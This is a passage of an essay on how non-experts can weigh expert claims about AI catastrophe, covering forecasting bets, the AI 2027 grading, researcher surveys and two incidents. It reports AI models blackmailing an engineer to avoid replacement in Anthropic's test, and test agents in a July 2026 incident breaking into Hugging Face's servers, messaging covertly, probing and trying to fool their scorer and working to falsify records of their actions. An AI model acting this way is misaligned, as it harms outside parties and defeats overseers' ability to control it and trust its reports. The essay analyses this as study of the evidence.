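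Christiano didn't think the bet tested much else. He called it a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for getting machines to prove theorems. He had originally written that an observer who gave them equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that this was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much, since neither man had thought carefully about the question.

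Suppose a novice thinks there is a one in ten chance that the better forecaster of the Olympiad is also the better judge of the danger. The gold medal then multiplies her odds that Yudkowsky is the better judge by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.1. If she began by trusting the two men equally, she now thinks there is a 52% chance that he is the better judge.

How much a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows about AI depends on the problems. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that a specialized system might win gold by brute force if none of the problems required much creativity. A medal for a general language model would be more informative, and language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold that year.

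A series of such bets would tell a novice more, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding any. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but it was hard to say when Yudkowsky could collect, because he would win only when the end looked too close for that growth to happen first. Christiano also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, and reported that they had found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

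### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. It describes month by month how an imaginary company automates coding and then AI research, and builds a superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the scenario's many predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

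For each numerical prediction, they estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's. If AI 2027 predicted that a quantity would double in twelve months and it took eighteen, the pace would be 67%. Overall, they found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Taken literally, this would move the scenario's rapid climb to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

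Grading their own work gave Kokotajlo and Lifland a lot of choices, and some of them changed the result:

- **Weights.** They averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the fifteen predictions one by one gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which they considered less important.
- **Data.** They had predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and recorded the best result as 74.5%. An outsider's review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), credited the same model with 80% and a later one with 82% by the end of September.
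- **Baselines.** The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of one version of their forecast and at 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had originally shown, which contained an error.
- **Changes of mind.** They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when they published the scenario, so this prediction scored badly. One of them told an outside reviewer at Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected this correction and not slow progress since.

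They don't seem to have used these choices to flatter themselves. Their headline figure of 65% is lower than the alternatives they rejected, and they published a spreadsheet that lets other people check the grades. Kokotajlo and Lifland also reported that their timelines had grown longer during 2025. The grades for the financial predictions have since improved a little. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion was already ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation lagged. In the exchange with Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead and the valuation now looked roughly on track.

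None of this tests the forecast that an AI might kill everyone. The numerical predictions were about computing power, test scores, money, the length of coding tasks and the speed of research, and an optimist who expected rapid, safe progress could have made all of them. The slower pace doesn't support the optimist either, because the same disaster could still happen two years later.

The graded prediction closest to the subject of catastrophe was about how AI systems would behave. AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 the public would see no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote limited the prediction to cases where users hadn't provoked the system. Grok then called itself MechaHitler. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this a potential counterexample but are unsure how much it should count, because users had prompted some of the behavior.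 If it does count, their prediction was too optimistic.

Some people trust AI 2027 because of Kokotajlo's earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast of the next few years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped to write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. The forecast was an achievement if few people expected the same things in 2021, but later readers have wondered whether the best-informed people of the time would have found it fairly standard. Nobody scored it against other forecasts made then, so a novice has to rely on what people remember.

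### Does accuracy transfer?

Alexander had earlier wondered, in Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness*, whether people who are right about one controversial question tend to be right about others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others. Archaeologists long believed that the Clovis people were the first inhabitants of the Americas, but it now seems likely that others arrived before them. Alexander suggested, by his own account only half joking, that if there is such a general factor, an investor could look for economists who believed in the earlier settlers when that was unpopular, and follow their economic advice.

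Alexander sees several reasons why the factor might be less useful than it sounds. People can be right about many subjects by agreeing with the experts on all of them, and a novice learns nothing from their success. He therefore suggests scoring people only where they depart from the consensus. A similar rule for AI forecasts would give credit only to people who beat a simple extension of the trend. The tournament's individual forecasters failed to beat one, though that result covers all topics, not just AI.

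Alexander also suspects that the factor might mostly identify people with bad judgement. Someone who believes in Bigfoot is probably worse than average at predicting the economy, but the best economist doesn't necessarily have the best views on archaeology. The tournament results fit this suspicion. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. That gap is ten times the one between the best and worst groups of participants. A record of accurate forecasts therefore seems much more useful for ruling out people with poor judgement than for choosing among people with good judgement, and the dispute over AI catastrophe has good forecasters on both sides.

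The best evidence for a general forecasting skill came from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which the same small group of volunteers consistently outperformed everyone else at forecasting world events. Many of them, including a pharmacist, knew little about international affairs. Alexander wanted to know whether they could also predict sports results, industry trends and the global temperature in 2030. The tournament gives part of the answer. Superforecasters with records in politics and economics roughly matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects, so some of their skill evidently transferred, but it transferred badly to the four AI results.

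Alexander also devised a rough measure of how well readers of Less Wrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded, matched their confidence to their accuracy. Better-calibrated readers gave slightly higher probabilities of a global catastrophe in the near future, but the correlation was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between readers. Less Wrong's readers had been hearing about AI risk for years, so even this small correlation may not hold for other people.

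A person can be right about one question for reasons that don't help with others. A reader of Alexander's essay gave the example of Aristotle, who proposed that there was land around the South Pole. In 1814 the navigator Matthew Flinders, who had decades of southern voyages to draw on, dismissed the idea as having "no probability". Aristotle was right, but Flinders would still have been a much better guide to the sea route to Australia.

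Some other successful forecasters disagree sharply with the tournament's superforecasters. A reader of the Institute's announcement listed a few forecasters with outstanding recent records and noted that several gave higher estimates of AI risk, but admitted that the sample was tiny. One was the forecasting team Samotsvety. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a hostile AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. These are different events, since an AI might take control without killing that many people, but the different definitions probably don't explain all of the twelvefold gap. A novice who decides to trust forecasters with excellent records still has to choose which of them to believe.

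## Whether experiments and accidents with AI systems supply the missing test

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, although nobody had told them to. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that leading AI models would resort to blackmail in a fictional office. Novices can recognize a break-in or blackmail without studying machine learning, so events like these might give them outcomes to compare with the experts' claims.

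An event belongs in an expert's track record only if it meets four requirements:

1. The expert made a claim before the event, in a text with a date.
2. The claim was detailed enough that it could have failed.
3. A rival expected something different.
4. A lay person can recognize the outcome.

Someone who warns that "AI will misbehave" doesn't meet the second requirement, because all software misbehaves sometimes. The third requirement is the same condition that proxy questions had to meet.

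### The blackmail experiment

Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of a test it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company gave the model access to invented emails implying that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

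Anthropic then tested 16 models for "agentic misalignment" and published the results in June 2025. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the term covers models that "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". When the scenario included both a conflict over goals and a threat of replacement, leading models resorted to blackmail at rates between 65% and 96%. Nolan (2025) put the higher figure in the headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

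The study does best on the fourth requirement, since anyone who reads a threatening email can see that it is a threat. It arguably meets the first too. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published a version of the idea that an AI can pursue almost any goal better by gaining power and resources, and a system that gets switched off can't pursue its goal at all. But the idea doesn't imply any particular rate of blackmail, so Bostrom could have said that 5% fitted it as well as 96% did.

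The third requirement is the hardest for this study to meet. A skeptic may think that a language model continues whatever story it receives, and that a story about a doomed machine that knows someone's guilty secret leads to blackmail. If a worried researcher gives a 90% chance that most leading models will resort to blackmail in this scenario, and the skeptic gives 80%, then seeing them do so multiplies a novice's odds in favor of the worried researcher by only about 1.1.

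### Lessons from ape language

Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of AI, thought that experiments like this one were repeating an old mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

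A chimpanzee named Washoe learned to use 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for him among wild chimpanzees in Africa. Terrace recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realizing it. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his analysis in 1979, the research lost its funding.

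In 1978 a novice could have seen that an ape was making signs, but not whether the signing was language. Similarly, a reader of Claude's threatening email can see the threat, but not whether the model has an aim that produced it.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in language that assumes they have beliefs and desires. The word "pretending" appears 137 times in one paper. They also say that Anthropic conceded, in the supplementary material for its blackmail study, that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study's blackmail rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would try blackmail in ordinary use.

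Researchers have told models to finish a set of problems and also to shut down partway through. When some models kept working, the researchers reported this as resistance. One suggestion from Summerfield and colleagues is to test models on a harmless conflict of the same kind, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. This would help to separate the two sides, because if the model wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown result may show only that contradictory instructions confuse it.

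Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone. I find this less reassuring than they seem to, because an actor's violence is staged, whereas a model with access to a real email account could send a real threat while playing a part. They accept that a model's ability to do harm is a risk in itself, but think the risk is much smaller if the model is obedient, since people can tell it what to do.

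A novice can judge some of this dispute. She can check whether researchers reported how often the behavior occurred and what they compared it with. She can give weight to a flaw both sides acknowledge, such as the lack of other options in the blackmail scenario. She can see that the critics praised the control condition in another Anthropic study, so they weren't dismissing everything the company published. But the two sides disagree about whether a model has goals, whether its written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer, and whether it would behave the same way outside an invented office, and she can't judge any of those questions.

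Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. They also grant that their comparison fails in one respect, since AI models are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are harder to dismiss as contrived, because the victim was a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

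In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents did not stay isolated but discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In its own technical report, published the same day, August 26, OpenAI said that agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended.

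A novice has good reason to believe that the Hugging Face breach happened. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility, and *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported it to law enforcement. Some people still called it a marketing stunt, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. If it had been a stunt, Hugging Face would have had to knowingly make a false report to law enforcement.

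The reports also give a rough idea of how common the behavior was, information that Summerfield and colleagues had complained was often missing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them joined the attack. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Both figures make the behavior look rare, but 700 agents still attacked Hugging Face.

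### Three explanations

Experts and commentators have offered three main explanations of the break-in: poor containment by OpenAI, agents gaming a test, and agents with dangerous aims.

**Poor containment** was the favorite explanation of people who thought others were exaggerating the incident. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, Newport argued on July 27 that the systems did what OpenAI had designed them to do when they got around restrictions and hacked into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* gives a similar view from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who says that talk of machines with intentions lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful.

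OpenAI's report supports much of this. On June 27 the company's staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They added protections and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes these missed signals.

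But weak security explains only how the agents got in, not why they tried. Their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in the target software. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned task. This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested on July 29 that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. A novice who made up her mind in July would have relied on a description that investigators corrected four weeks later.

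**Test-gaming** explains much more about why the agents tried. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues say the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but expected the automatic scorer to disqualify any agent that hadn't earned its answer properly. On this account, most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. The scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

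**Dangerous aims** are harder to establish. The investigators found agents working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and some ended their runs early to gather information that would help the others. In a summary published the next day under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; they were trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which may explain what looked like self-sacrifice. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that the agents could have done all this without feeling loyalty or fearing death.

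Even if the system was only gaming a test, Hugging Face's servers were no safer. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model, because training sometimes rewarded it. If a system learns to pursue a high score and will break into a company to get one, it arguably already has a dangerous aim, even if that aim has a mundane origin. The people who say "test-gaming" and the people who say "dangerous aims" may then agree about this incident but disagree about the future. The first group expects companies to train the habit away, and the second expects it to grow along with the systems' abilities.

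Outsiders are badly placed to settle this. Most of the evidence is in records of about 1,300 agent runs, which OpenAI holds. The investigators spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they stand by their conclusions. Because they couldn't read all the records, they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. In a comment on a LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding "extremely restrictive terms".

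Some of these obstacles are like the secrecy around the Federal Reserve's portfolio in 2008, in that a court or regulator could remove them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behavior and whether the planned remedies would work. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Even after such an inquiry, a novice would need to trust whoever read the records.

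### Who had predicted it

Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, calls the break-in "exactly what doomers predicted" and concludes that their other predictions are now more likely. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) says more cautiously that AI safety researchers and policy analysts had been warning for years.

General warnings came before the break-in, including Bostrom's argument in 2014 and Yudkowsky and Soares's list of misbehavior in 2025. Neither gives a date or a probability for an event like this one, so neither would have been proved wrong if no break-in had happened in July. A year before the break-in, *Lessons from a Chimp* also said that highly capable systems with vague objectives might pursue them by harmful means, perhaps including subterfuge. Its wording was equally cautious, and critics of the research on scheming wrote it.

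There was better advance evidence of test-gaming, which OpenAI was publishing on a decade ago. In a 2025 experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. The critics accept the finding for o3. Agents that faced an impossible task and attacked the scoring system resemble the chess-playing model more than the blackmailing one. A forecaster on either side of the catastrophe argument who took the chess result seriously therefore had good grounds for predicting something like what happened in July.

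Pueyo's inference depends heavily on which rival view is considered. Suppose a worried forecaster had given a 60% chance of such a break-in by the end of 2026, and someone who thought AI systems merely follow instructions had given 20%. The event would triple a novice's odds in favor of the forecaster. But a critic of careless companies who doesn't expect AI ever to threaten humanity might also have given 60%, and then the event wouldn't favor the forecaster over the critic. Pueyo also predicts that AI systems will copy themselves across the internet and try to neutralize humans, but this requires some reason to think that chasing a test score leads to such behavior.

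The people who had denied the danger mostly hadn't denied this. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster looks weaker now that AI agents have broken into another company, but he could reply that the agents weren't alive and were pursuing a score that people had set for them. Barnett and colleagues had expected people to notice and fix problems along the way. OpenAI did notice the problems, though late, and says it is fixing them. The rise in cheating during training is some evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view that models are becoming easier to control, though it comes from an unreleased research model.

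The event surprised some of the worried experts too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before she joined the investigation, including the number of agents, how much they communicated and their motive, which she had assumed was to steal answers. So a well-informed person who worries about AI takeover misjudged the incident even after the first news of it.

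She now thinks that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, though nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. One commenter on her essay asked how a takeover would happen, and another wondered why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection.

Cotra also made a more specific claim at the end of August, writing that within six months agents would probably be capable of maintaining a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. The deadline is around the end of February 2027, and many people would bet against the claim. It will still be hard to check, because agents that succeeded would be hidden, and agents might have the ability without using it. She could make this easier by agreeing with a skeptic on a controlled test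 before February.

Other readers moved less far than Pueyo or Cotra. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who wrote *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* had thought extinction unlikely, partly because society would eventually react, and still expects that reaction. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that people are losing control of AI agents. The views of famous figures changed little, since Hinton's 10% and LeCun's "zero concerns" both came after the break-in.

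### Which claims became easier to check

Novices' ability to check experts improved most for **capability claims**. Before July 2026 a person could say that AI agents were unable to attack a real company without a human directing them. Anyone who predicted that this would still be true at the end of 2026 was wrong, and a novice can see that without knowing how the attack worked. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of its kind. On this point, novices can now check the experts about as easily as they can in aviation.

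Claims about dangerous aims have moved from the island into the swamp, where tests exist but outsiders struggle to follow them. The behavior is public, and the agents left records that experts can read. Better experiments could help more than further accidents, especially if both sides write down their predictions first. Until then, a novice can reject both the claim that nothing unintended happened and the claim that the agents were plotting against humanity, because both go beyond what the investigators found.

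A **catastrophe with survivors** is only slightly easier to assess. The July incident shows that a leading company can lose control of its agents for days without realizing it, so one step in the worried side's argument is no longer hypothetical. But the company regained control, and the worst reported harm was to computer systems. People who expect a permanent loss of control and people who expect a series of repairable accidents could both have expected such an incident.

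Predictions of extinction are no easier to check than before. The break-in doesn't show how often such accidents grow into something that kills everyone, and a hundred more accidents of the same size would show only that those hundred did not grow that far.

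## What the other lay tests of trustworthiness are worth without a track record

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but a novice can still watch the experts argue, count how many take each side, look up their degrees and ask who pays them. Each test requires her to infer something she can't see from something she can, such as that the expert who wins an argument knows more than his rival. In medicine or engineering, people can check whether good arguers also get good results, but in a field where outsiders never see results, she has to take the inference on trust.

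### Winning an argument

Goldman thinks an expert's argument can give a novice reason to believe its conclusion in two ways. She may see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. This seldom happens, because she can't check most of the premises and the rival expert disputes how much they prove. Or she may judge the experts by how they perform in the debate. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal to every piece of evidence his rival offers, and the rival never rebuts his. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but she can infer that the first expert probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

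Goldman gives less weight to speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. Levy (2024) is more skeptical in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he expects well-prepared debaters to look better than experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. If he is right, rebuttals mostly show familiarity with the issues and practice at arguing.

Suppose that experts who know a subject well can answer 80% of objections and that less knowledgeable ones can answer 40%. Hearing a speaker answer an objection then doubles a novice's odds that the speaker knows the subject well. If polished amateurs can also answer 80%, her odds stay the same. In engineering, somebody could find out which figures are right by checking whether the engineers who answered objections also built sound bridges, but nobody can do this kind of check for debates about extinction.

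Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives an example from September 2026. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested it could do the work itself in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes everything collapse.

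A novice can see that each of these remarks is relevant, but not whether a superintelligence would get the pieces in the right order. She should also notice how easy it is to answer a practical objection by assuming that the machine would be clever enough to overcome it, whether or not that is true. Skeptics can just as easily answer that engineers will notice any problem and fix it in time.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

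A novice might side with whichever view has more experts behind it. Goldman's first objection is that if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them repeating his claim add no evidence for it. The same is true of people who pass on a rumor without checking it.

He then proves something more general. Call the claim H, and let X stand for "expert X believes H". When the novice learns X, she should multiply her odds on H by the likelihood ratio

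P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)

This is the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that he would believe it if it were false. Now she learns that a second expert, Y, believes H too. By the rules of probability, the ratio for both together is

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports the claim. The second measures what Y's agreement adds, by comparing how often Y agrees with X when X is right and when X is wrong. If Y agrees equally often in both cases, the second bracket equals 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y doesn't always copy X, whether he agrees 90% of the time or 40%.

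For example, suppose X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Learning that X believes H then doubles the novice's odds on H. If Y would agree with X 90% of the time whether or not X was right, Y's agreement leaves those odds unchanged. If Y would agree 90% of the time when X was right but 45% of the time when X was wrong, Y's agreement doubles them again, to four times their original value.

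Y can be useful in this way without having heard of X, for instance by running a separate experiment. He can also listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. So experts can influence one another and still add evidence, as long as they would sometimes catch one another's mistakes. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume independence until they have reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share influences.

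Independence isn't enough either, because each expert also has to be more reliable than chance. Suppose 1,000 experts independently reach the same conclusion. If each opinion multiplies the odds of that conclusion by 1.01, together they multiply the odds by about 21,000. But if the field's methods are slightly misleading, so that each opinion multiplies the odds by 0.99, together they divide the odds by about 23,000. A novice on a cognitive island can't tell which of these cases applies.

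When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI could kill everyone. Chivers reported that prominent researchers had backed him, including Christiano. Christiano took the other side of the Olympiad bet from Yudkowsky, which gives a novice some reason to think he doesn't simply echo other worried people. The bet isn't evidence that he is right about extinction.

### What 1,489 researchers think

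*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research project that regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. The survey, from December 2024, asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, 1,489 people answered this question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The results were not published until September 2026, but the researchers had answered about a year and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face.

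The commentator Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Because the median is 10%, about as many researchers fall above that figure as below it, so a novice can't learn from counting them whether 10% is too high. The count is more useful against the idea that the risk is negligible, since about three-quarters gave at least 1%, but it helps her only if the researchers are somewhat reliable on this question and somewhat independent.

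They publish at the same conferences, and many have probably read the same few arguments about extinction. If n people's errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their answers is only as accurate as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

answers with unrelated errors. With 1,489 people and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. A million respondents would still be worth only ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring people's errors requires the right answer.

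About a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, roughly one in twenty of those contacted would have put it at 10% or more. So the survey refutes the claim that hardly any AI researchers take the danger seriously. A novice can check that claim because it is about what researchers think.

The rise in their median from 5% to 10% in a year doesn't show that their concern doubled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. The mean then rose by less than two points, and because people like round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The wording may matter too, since according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 round asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and one of them had already produced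 a median of 10%.

Three of the four versions of the question gave 5%, which suggests that the extinction figure doesn't depend much on wording. Other forecasts are much less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different wordings can produce substantially different answers in surveys of this kind. In 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task, unaided, by 2047, but an even chance of being able to fully take over every occupation only by 2116. It is hard to see why taking over every occupation would require another 69 years if machines already did every task better than people.

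A novice can notice that inconsistency without knowing any computer science, and it gives her a reason to trust the researchers' forecasts less. But she can't tell from it whether their estimate of extinction risk is too high or too low.

The result of a headcount also depends on who is counted. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, but they had chosen to attend, and their question was worded differently. Many experts have signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, and the list of signatures leaves out everyone who read it and declined to sign.

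### Degrees and prizes

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate is therefore good evidence of knowledge only if the examiners had knowledge to pass on. They got their own credentials from earlier examiners, and this chain of certification needs to start with people whose success outsiders could see.

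In surgery, credentials reflect real expertise, but a profession can also demand many credentials without having much to teach. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful, despite the profession's emphasis on credentials.

AI researchers' credentials come from success that people can see, such as computers that recognize faces and write software. A prize for that work is a good reason to believe the winner about how neural networks learn. But no examiner has ever known the right answer to a question about human extinction, so no one has earned a credential by answering one correctly.

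Credentials can still help a novice judge parts of a catastrophe claim, since some steps in the argument may belong to fields with track records even though the conclusion doesn't. Xing, for example, has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. Microbiologists have visible successes such as vaccines and antibiotics, so she has good reason to believe him when he says that assembling a virus is difficult. She has much less reason to defer to him about whether a superintelligence could overcome the difficulty.

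Levy points out that in long-running disputes both sides usually have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was allied with people who worked to spread doubt about climate science. People who distrust the mainstream can also set up their own institutions and award their own prizes.

### Who gains from being believed

If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about his rival, and nothing else to go on, Goldman says she should trust the rival more. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Researchers sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies.

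If both groups studied equally good drugs, the nonprofit studies were always right, and company studies never criticized a good drug, then 38 of every 100 drugs deserved criticism and company studies criticized only 5 of them. Company studies would have found nothing wrong with 87% of the bad drugs (33 of 38) and all of the good ones. A company study that finds nothing wrong would therefore multiply the odds that a drug is good by only 1.15, while one that criticizes a drug would be very convincing.

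A biased endorsement is nearly worthless as evidence because, like a follower's agreement with a guru, it is almost as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. If a reader discovers that a study endorsing a drug was biased, she should mostly return to what she believed before she read it, rather than conclude that the drug is bad.

Comparing company-sponsored drug studies with nonprofit ones could mislead, since companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. But the comparison at least lets readers estimate the effect of sponsorship. In the argument about AI catastrophe, no neutral group knows the right answers, and it's hard to find experts without a stake.

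Hinton pointed out Nvidia's interest in rapid AI development, but people who give warnings have interests too. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The nonprofit would presumably find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying. The article also quotes Evan Hubinger, who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Anthropic, which pays him to make AI safe, gains if customers trust its products, but his specialty matters more if they are dangerous. The commentators have interests as well. Mechanize, whose founders wrote one of the main attacks on predictions of doom, sponsors Hanania's post. He discloses this and says that he gets credit for applicants who use his links.

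Smartmania describes interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Someone who sincerely fears AI might therefore stay or leave, so a novice can't infer much from a researcher's choice.

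Statements against a person's own interest are more informative. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, which is good evidence that he believes it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. These researchers work in the field they want to slow down, although a university researcher might lose little if the biggest companies had to pause. Such evidence makes it more likely that the speakers are sincere, but sincere people can be badly wrong.

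Goldman adds that a whole field may share a bias, such as a tendency to exaggerate its findings to attract funding. This is much harder for a novice to detect, because the experts she might ask would share it.

### Elizabeth Anderson's criteria

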